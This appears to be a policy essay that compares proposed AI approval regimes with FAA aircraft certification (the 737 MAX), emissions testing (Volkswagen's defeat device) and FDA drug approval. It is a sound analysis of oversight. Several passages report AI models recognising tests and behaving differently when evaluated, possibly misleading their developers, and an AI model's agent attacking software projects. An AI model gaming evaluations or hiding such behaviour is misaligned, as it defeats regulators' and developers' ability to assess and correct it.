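How useful it is to count chips depends on what governments want to know. If the United States and China agreed to stop very large training runs, each would mainly need to know whether the other was cheating, and they could eventually find out by counting chips, without measuring any model's abilities. Inspectors under the SAFE AI Act would have to learn more, because a commerce secretary deciding whether to block a model has to know what it can do, and the number of chips used to train it is only a weak clue.

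## Aircraft: certification by the manufacturer's own staff and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already has the kind of power that the SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary. No airline may fly a new type of aircraft until the agency has approved it. The FAA has to judge how a complicated machine will behave, and it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. In 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

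### How the FAA approves a design

The manufacturer first describes its design to the FAA, including anything new or unusual. The two sides then agree on which rules apply and on a plan of analyses, laboratory tests and flights to show that the aircraft meets them. The manufacturer does most of this work, and FAA pilots later fly the aircraft to check the manufacturer's data. If the FAA finds that the design complies with every rule, it issues a type certificate. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Type certification of the MAX lasted from 2012 to 2017.

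The certification rules are public, and under one of them engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure by its effect. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure, which makes the crew's job noticeably harder, about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. If 3,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet could have 90 failures a year at the limit for "major" and one in about 110 years at the limit for "catastrophic". The grade therefore determines how often a failure is allowed to happen, and it can depend on a guess about how quickly a pilot would react.

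A manufacturer that updates an old design can keep the unchanged parts under older rules. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied for the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing also obtained an exception from modern rules on crew alerts by arguing that compliance would be impractical and expensive. The 737 is Boeing's only family of airliners without a system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first.

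### Why Boeing employees did the FAA's checking

Congress has let the FAA delegate checks to private experts since 1958. By 2020 about 7,500 people held this authority, compared with about 1,340 staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service. Many delegates work for the manufacturer whose products they check, but are supposed to represent the FAA when checking them. They are not allowed to approve exemptions or unproven technology.

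The FAA would need the manufacturer's staff even with a bigger budget. Congress gave it about $1.7 billion for aviation safety in 2024, about 170 times CAISI's $10 million. But engineers who join the agency gradually lose touch with the newest technology, while the manufacturer's staff work on it every day. Defenders of delegation argue that an agency that checked everything itself would fall behind and delay safety improvements. They could also point out that US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on roughly ten million flights a year.

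In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. According to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the transportation department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later found that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff to oversee about 1,500 delegates. That is about 32 delegates per staff member, and only 25 of the 47 were engineers or technical project managers.

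A month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers objected to a plan to check less before approval and audit more afterwards. They warned that the audits would probably miss unsafe features. The warning was sound, although the unions had an interest in keeping the work inside the agency.

### How MCAS gained power

The MAX's larger engines sat differently from those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was too high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In certain conditions, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

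At first MCAS could act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners do not normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act repeatedly. Boeing had built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

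Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing still classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to rely on one sensor. If it had used that pilot's result, it would have needed a much safer design.

### What the FAA was told

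In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", and planned to present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed. Boeing was promising airlines that experienced 737 pilots would not need simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did.

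On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Other people at the FAA did know about the new version, including the test pilots who flew with it that summer. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators "on numerous occasions". But the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not heard about it, according to Courthouse News's account of the inspector general's findings. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes.

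A panel of US and foreign aviation authorities also examined the approval and criticised the FAA's poor grasp of MCAS and the pressure on Boeing's delegates (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019)). The panel thought that FAA specialists who understood the system would probably have demanded a separate "issue paper", a document used to work through an unusual feature. None of the 88 issue papers that the FAA and Boeing produced for the MAX dealt specifically with MCAS.

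The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it gave up this last chance to look closely at the system. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

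### The five months between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots tried to counteract it until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and saved the flight by telling the crew which switches to use. The captain of that earlier flight reported some of the warnings afterwards but didn't mention the switches.

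The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself, but let the MAX keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. According to Gates, the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS only in January 2019. FAA staff then concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment, though they identified no breach of the rules.

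Managers were still reviewing it on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA had the legal power to ground it sooner but waited more than four months after the first crash. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took Fable 5 offline about a day after officials heard of Amazon's findings, although nobody had shown that the model had hurt anyone.

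### Why the checks failed

The inquiries assign blame differently. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency served the company it was supposed to oversee. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was inadequate. Both accounts can be right, because the rules let Boeing withhold a good deal of information.

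The ten-second simulator result is the clearest example of withheld information. Boeing cited it in internal documents for years, and no rule required the company to share it with the FAA. Some of Boeing's conduct was worse than silence. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud.)

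The FAA also struggled to judge the information it did receive. It relied on Boeing to point out which changes from earlier 737s were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. Relevant information was spread across different FAA offices, and more paperwork would not have solved the problem without someone who had the time and expertise to put it together.

Pressure on delegates made both problems worse. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2015, one delegate asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, a Boeing employee wrongly assured another colleague that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty. The committee found no sign that delegates with concerns took them to the FAA, and acknowledged that the rules did not always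 require them to. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

I think a duty to disclose bad test results would have been the simplest remedy. The FAA might have missed the importance of a revised software limit buried in a long document, but it would have been less likely to overlook a test pilot's report that a slow reaction could destroy the aircraft.

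### Reform, the door plug and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. It can impose larger fines for pressuring delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In February 2021, Boeing settled two cases that included allegations of such pressure for $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

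The law cannot guarantee honest tests. While the FAA was re-examining the MAX after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee. The original certification had relied on a wrong assumption about those reaction times. The inspector general's website still lists two of the office's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs.

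In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the removal. The approved design included the bolts, so a better type certification would not have prevented the accident. The FAA responded by limiting production and sending more inspectors into the factories.

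By then the FAA had already withdrawn Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. (AeroCorner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) wrongly dates the withdrawal to the door-plug accident.) In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Both found similar production quality, so since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the regulator's trust as crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production.

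Alternating weeks was a clever way to test the delegates, and AI regulators could copy it by repeating a sample of a developer's evaluations and comparing the results. But it tested whether Boeing's staff could check a finished aircraft against a known design, which is much easier than judging a new system such as MCAS.

The FAA says the change frees its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. The FAA also lost staff in February 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed almost 400 of the agency's roughly 45,000 employees. The transportation secretary said none held critical safety jobs, but a union said those dismissed included assistants who support safety inspectors.

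### What AI regulators lack, and what they share with the FAA

When an aircraft crashes, the investigators are people who neither built nor approved it. The NTSB has been independent of the transportation department, and so of the FAA, since 1975. It cannot write safety rules or approve aircraft, so it has no such decisions of its own to defend. Airlines must report accidents immediately, manufacturers must report certain defects, and investigators can read the flight recorders. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, so Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two 737 MAX crashes. This independence is imperfect. Ethiopia was investigating a state-owned airline, and the NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

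AI has no such investigator. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026, AISI, which had run the test, and Anthropic, which had built the model, carried out the two main investigations. Both published embarrassing findings, but nobody could have compelled them to. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting make information in aviation more dependable than it would be if companies followed only their own incentives. A government could create an AI accident investigator without first agreeing on how to measure capability, because the investigator would examine incidents that had already happened.

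Type approval would be harder to copy for AI. An aircraft has a known job, and its engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, or show that it will cause a disaster less than once in a billion hours. The timescales also differ. The FAA spent about five years on the MAX, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 in less than three months.

Government AI testers, like the FAA, depend on the maker's engineers, and Anthropic's offer to lend them staff and computing power could deepen that dependence. Brundage and colleagues warn against AI companies "checking their own homework". Boeing's delegates did much the same with official authority, and their worries about MCAS did not reach the FAA even though they had a formal duty to it. Engineers on loan from a developer could still be very useful for setting up a model and getting the best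 performance from it. The government's own staff should choose the tests and see the raw results, and the developer should have to tell them about any later change that lets the model do more without a person's approval. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after its early briefings to the FAA, and the engineers certifying the aircraft kept using an outdated description.

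## Cars: self-certification and the Volkswagen emissions fraud

Carmakers in the United States declare for themselves that a new model meets the published safety standards. They can then sell it without government approval, though officials check some cars afterwards. The system for exhaust emissions is stricter and closer to the one for aircraft, because the maker needs a certificate before selling any cars. Volkswagen obtained those certificates for years by installing software that detected when a car was undergoing the official test.

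### How carmakers certify their own cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the transportation department, writes safety standards for brakes, seat belts, door locks and dozens of other features. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the law requires each standard to be "stated in objective terms" and requires manufacturers to use "reasonable care" when they certify a car. A new manufacturer must tell the agency who it is and what it builds no later than 30 days after it starts production.

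NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency's compliance office checks these declarations. Each year the office chooses some models, buys them from ordinary dealers to get the same cars customers do, and pays independent laboratories to test them. The laboratories follow step-by-step procedures that the makers can read. If a car fails, its maker can examine it, check the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. If NHTSA still thinks the car breaks a standard and the maker won't recall it, the agency can hold a public hearing and make a final decision.

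NHTSA may not test a car until customers have been driving it for some time. The agency crash-tested a 2024 Tesla Cybertruck on 18 December 2024 (photograph in Fortune, 2025), about a year after Tesla delivered the first ones. It published its report within four weeks of the test.

A car can also meet every standard and still be dangerous. If NHTSA or the maker finds a safety defect, the maker has to tell the owners and fix it, usually free of charge. The agency can act even if it has no standard for the part that failed. The European Commission can already order the recall of an AI model. A similar power would help other AI regulators because they have so few standards, though they would still have to decide what counts as a defect in a model.

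Unusual car designs are harder for NHTSA to check. In a 2020 Federal Register notice, the agency confirmed that its test procedures apply to its own testing, and that manufacturers do not have to design cars that can be tested this way. A company could therefore certify a car that NHTSA has no established way to test.

### Why emissions are different

Under the Clean Air Act, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each group of similar cars in each model year. According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, the carmaker's application must include its results from the official test, and must describe and justify every device that can change how the emission controls work. The EPA will not certify a car with a "defeat device", which is broadly a device that weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason. California's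 Air Resources Board issues its own approvals under rules at least as strict.

For the test, a technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, and drives it through a published sequence of speeds. Using the same sequence for every car makes the results comparable, but it also means the maker's engineers know in advance, second by second, how the technician will drive.

### Teaching a car to recognise the test

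In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. The main obstacle was a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air and damage health. Supervisors realised that they could not meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so their engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence of speeds used in the official emissions test. The car ran its emission controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where it could emit up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger engine that injected a fluid into the exhaust to break down NOx. Using less fluid on the road allowed a smaller tank, which left more room for luggage.

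Some engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues that the function, borrowed from Audi, was "pure" test-beating and that they could not use it in that form in the American cars. That November, a supervisor heard the objections and told the team to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

Around 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. The software also began checking the steering, because the wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in older cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

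The EPA required far more information before sale than NHTSA did, yet its officials missed the fraud. Volkswagen staff explained the emission controls to them in detail but did not mention the software. When officials measured the cars themselves, they used the standard tests, which the software had been written to recognise.

### The road measurements

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a small research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, and was not trying to catch Volkswagen. It looked to diesels sold in America because they had to meet stricter limits. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University received an award of about $69,000.

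Between March and May 2013 the team fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The team drove the cars through Californian cities, on highways and in the hills, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. It also tested the two Volkswagens in the California regulator's laboratory, where it checked the portable instruments against the laboratory's. The results below are from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The NOx limit was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

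| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on hilly roads, where it was about 10 times the limit |

The gap was even more surprising because the team had warmed up the engines before each road test. The laboratory test includes a cold start, after which diesels usually emit more NOx.

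Still, these results did not prove fraud. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and earlier European research had found that diesels exceeded their limits on the road by four to seven times on average. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a gap of three or four times would not have been surprising. The US had no standard for testing light vehicles on the road, so Volkswagen could plausibly blame the test conditions.

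### From the study to the admission

After the researchers presented their results in March 2014, California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran more tests. Volkswagen's managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. They offered technical explanations and repairs, including a voluntary recall in December 2014. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulator that the software existed on 3 September 2015, about 17 months after the presentation. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen 15 days later.

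Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. According to GlobalSpec's *VW Pleads Guilty in Emission Scandal*, the company admitted installing the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide.

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. The total is about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each affected car in the United States. Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees, and the company had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years. In 1974, Volkswagen had settled another American case over defeat devices for $120,000. The maximum penalty under California's AI law is $1 million, which is much closer to the 1974 settlement than to the $20 billion total.

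### How testing changed

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its regular checks would include screening for defeat devices (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it. Carder and colleagues suggested going further, with "surprise" test sequences or ones that regulators changed from time to time. European officials were already working on a road test for new models before the scandal broke (ICCT, 2014), and the EU later made one compulsory.

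Any fixed test that the maker knows in advance is open to this kind of cheating. The researchers were able to expose it by measuring cars in ordinary use because they could get the cars without Volkswagen's help. They also had an agreed unit, grams of NOx per kilometre, so the argument was about why the road results were so high, not how to measure emissions. But outsiders could test the cars this way only once they were on sale.

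### When an AI model recognises a test

AI models can also recognise tests, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5.1 was really safer than Mythos 5. Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive regulators, but a model may learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

This makes the problem harder to investigate. Volkswagen's fraud involved emails, meetings and engineers who had objected, and any of those engineers could have told a regulator. An AI developer might have no such evidence to hand over, because the model could have misled the developer's staff as well. Large fines can deter people from planning a fraud, but they cannot deter something nobody planned. They can still give a developer a reason to look for it.

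A surprise test would also be less reliable for a language model than for a car. Volkswagen's software checked for a few specific signs of a test, so testers could defeat it by driving an unfamiliar route. A language model can recognize a test from almost any detail, such as an implausible company name or a task that seems too neat, and testers may not know which detail it used.

The nearest equivalent to a road test is to study what an AI model does for real customers. Developers hold most of the records of that use, and customers have good reasons to want them kept private. Somebody would also have to judge whether each action was harmful, because no instrument can measure harm the way one can measure NOx.

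A developer could still cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did, for example by recognising a government tester's account and sending its requests to a more cautious model. Just as NHTSA buys cars from dealers, government testers could guard against this inexpensively by repeating some of their tests through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot link to them, then comparing the results. This would catch a developer that treated them differently from other customers, but not a model that recognised the test from its content.

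### Fewer staff and a reliance on crash reports

NHTSA has lost many employees. In February 2025, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team eliminated jobs at the agency, which had investigated fatal crashes involving Tesla, Musk's car company. A spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the previous administration had expanded NHTSA by 30%, and that the agency was still considerably larger than four years earlier. By July, more than a quarter of its staff were taking buyouts, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees.

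Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. If the spokesman's percentage was right, NHTSA had roughly 600 employees before its expansion, more than it has now. More staff would not solve every problem, since in December 2024, before the cuts, the agency still had not finished 19 of the 57 rules that Congress had ordered since 2012.

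Cars increasingly drive themselves, and laboratory crash tests reveal little about how well a car's software drives. NHTSA therefore relies on the companies for information. Since 2021 it has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reports give the agency timely notice of crashes on real roads so that it can respond to safety concerns.

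According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if the driving software was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was serious enough, for example because it killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash if the software had handed control back to the driver just before impact.

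NHTSA eased the reporting rules in June 2025. Its chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The reports are likely to matter more as driverless cars spread. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), regulators are cutting rules while preparing for these cars on a large scale.

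Companies do not always report fully. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The agency fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024. A crash like that leaves an injured person, a damaged car and often a video, so a company will struggle to hide it for long. But an AI agent's attack on a computer system can stay hidden for months, as the one on RubyGems did.

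## Medicines: proof before sale, for a stated use

Before a drug company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe enough and that it works. Congress began requiring companies to show that new medicines were safe in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed about 100 people. It added the requirement to prove that they worked in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had held off approving, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries.

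### How the FDA gets its evidence

Before a company gives a new drug to anyone, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. If it raises no objection, the company can begin testing, usually in three phases. The numbers below are the FDA's rough figures.

| Phase | People in a typical trial | What the company wants to learn | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
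|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Which doses people can safely take | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a dummy pill or an existing treatment | 25 to 30% |

On these figures, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

The plan for each main trial names an endpoint, the measure used to judge whether the drug worked, such as the number of patients who have a stroke within two years. The company has to choose the endpoint before it sees the results, so it cannot measure 20 things and report only the one that came out well. For large trials, the company can ask the FDA to agree to the design in writing.

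When the company applies for approval, it sends data on individual patients as well as its own summary. FDA statisticians can redo the analysis and sometimes reach a different answer. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trials and compare patients' files with the data the company sent. They also inspect factories. If a factory refuses to let them in, the law treats its medicines as adulterated, and the company cannot sell them. But in 2007 the health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had visited only about 1% of trial sites over six years.

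The FDA aims to decide on most drugs with a new active ingredient within a year of receiving the application, or within eight months if the drug could be a major advance. Companies pay for much of this work. In the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

The FDA has a budget of about $7 billion a year. It spends roughly a third of that on human medicines, more than 200 times CAISI's whole budget. Company fees cover about two-thirds of the spending on medicines. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to cut 3,500 of the FDA's roughly 20,000 jobs. The health department promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but the cuts included staff who booked the inspectors' travel, and the agency later called some employees back.

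### What silence costs the company

The company still knows more than the FDA does. It designed the drug, chose the hospitals for the trials and heard its own scientists' doubts. But a gap in the evidence hurts the company first. If FDA reviewers cannot tell whether a drug damages the liver, they can refuse approval until the company finds out, without having to prove that it does. The company cannot sell the drug in the meantime.

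With AI models, the burden of proof falls mostly on the government, even in the EU, so a model usually stays on the market when a test result is missing.

Filing plans in advance also makes it hard to hide a trial with bad results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA records on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors. Companies had registered 74 trials with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in print and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%.

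Readers of AI system cards are in much the same position as those doctors. A regulator could borrow the remedy without adopting the rest of drug approval. Before running each dangerous-capability test, developers would register it and state what result would count as a failure. They would then report the outcome, even if they abandoned the test, so officials could see which registered tests had gone unreported.

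### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Vioxx was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in the trials before approval, and the results did not show a higher risk of heart attacks.

In 2000 Merck finished a larger trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older drug, in about 8,000 patients. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not show whether this was true because no group had taken a placebo. An article about the trial in a leading medical journal left out three of the 20 heart attacks, but Merck had reported them to the FDA.

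So the FDA had more of the worrying data than the journal's readers did. But it did not get a warning about heart risks onto the label until April 2002, because at the time it could not order a company to change a label and had to negotiate.

The clearest evidence came from a trial that Merck was running to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. This trial did have a dummy pill. By September 2004, heart attacks, strokes or similar events had affected 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 in the dummy-pill group, which was almost the same size. Merck withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later used the records of a large American health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

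Heart attacks are common among older people with painful joints, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the drug. Detecting the risk meant comparing large groups of people who took the drug with similar people who did not. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies after approval, and told it to build a system for searching insurers' and hospitals' records. Drug companies do not own those records, whereas an AI developer holds most of the records of how people use its model.

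### Why approval depends on a stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, dose and group of patients, rather than declaring it safe in general. It judges whether the benefit to those patients outweighs the harm. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug was as dangerous as it had been in 1962, but these patients had more to gain from it.

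Doctors may still prescribe a drug for conditions outside its stated use, and they often do, but the company may not advertise it for those conditions. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a medicine's stated condition, dose and patient group, so officials have no single benefit to weigh against the risk. They also cannot test it by checking whether it does its job well, because they worry most about what else it can do. Drug trials can miss side effects too, but doctors know which organs to examine, and patients are not trying to cause side effects.

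The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that is often critical of the AI industry, concluded that the FDA's approach would work best for finished AI applications. It described identifying all the possible harms of the underlying models beforehand as a "potentially intractable" problem. For those models, it suggested looking instead at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole banking system, and requiring developers to document their models so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

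### An AI product that does fit

The FDA already regulates narrow AI products. By May 2024, it had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. Most of these devices do one job, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan.

Since 5 October 2026, a pilot in Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Up to the 500th patient, doctors review decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

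Officials can test this system in much the way they test a medicine. They know the condition, the patients and every treatment the system can choose. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, for example, so a tester can check that the system asks whether a patient is pregnant. Officials can also use an established endpoint, because the FDA has companies test acne drugs by counting spots and having a doctor rate the skin after about 12 weeks.

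The pilot requires less proof than the FDA would for a new drug. The doctors check whether the AI chose a reasonable treatment, which is quicker than finding out whether patients got better. There is no comparison group of patients who see a human doctor instead. An error that affects one patient in 200 would probably not appear among the first 100. But the treatments are mild and familiar, and the state can stop the pilot, so gradually loosening supervision seems reasonable.

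Software also changes in ways that a pill does not. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Since 2022, US regulators have been able to approve planned changes to medical software in advance if the maker explains how it will test them. This is a partial solution because it depends on the maker knowing what the next version is for.

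If a prescribing product runs on a general-purpose model, officials learn almost nothing about the model by approving the product. The model could pass every test on acne and still be able to break into the clinic's network.

### Proposals to approve models before release

The best-known argument for going further is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote after interviewing 20 experts. They compared large AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers, and found the models at least as complex and more novel. They recommended that a model need regulatory approval before it reaches the market, with outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer, and that some high-risk applications need separate approval. They acknowledged that deciding what a model must do to pass "will require significant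 work".

They also wanted AI regulators to have budgets like those of regulators in other safety-critical fields. By their figures, Britain's aviation regulator had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator had about £90 million and 700 staff.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for studying the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a company to run certain experiments and get a government licence that depends on the results. They thought it might suit frontier AI badly for several reasons. Officials would struggle to define the product, since developers, cloud companies and app makers all shape what users receive. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. AI can also harm people who never used the product, whereas a bad drug mostly hurts the people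 who take it. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but thought governments should first learn from lighter rules and better tests. *Certified Safe* is more favourable to approval, but it also lists groundwork governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

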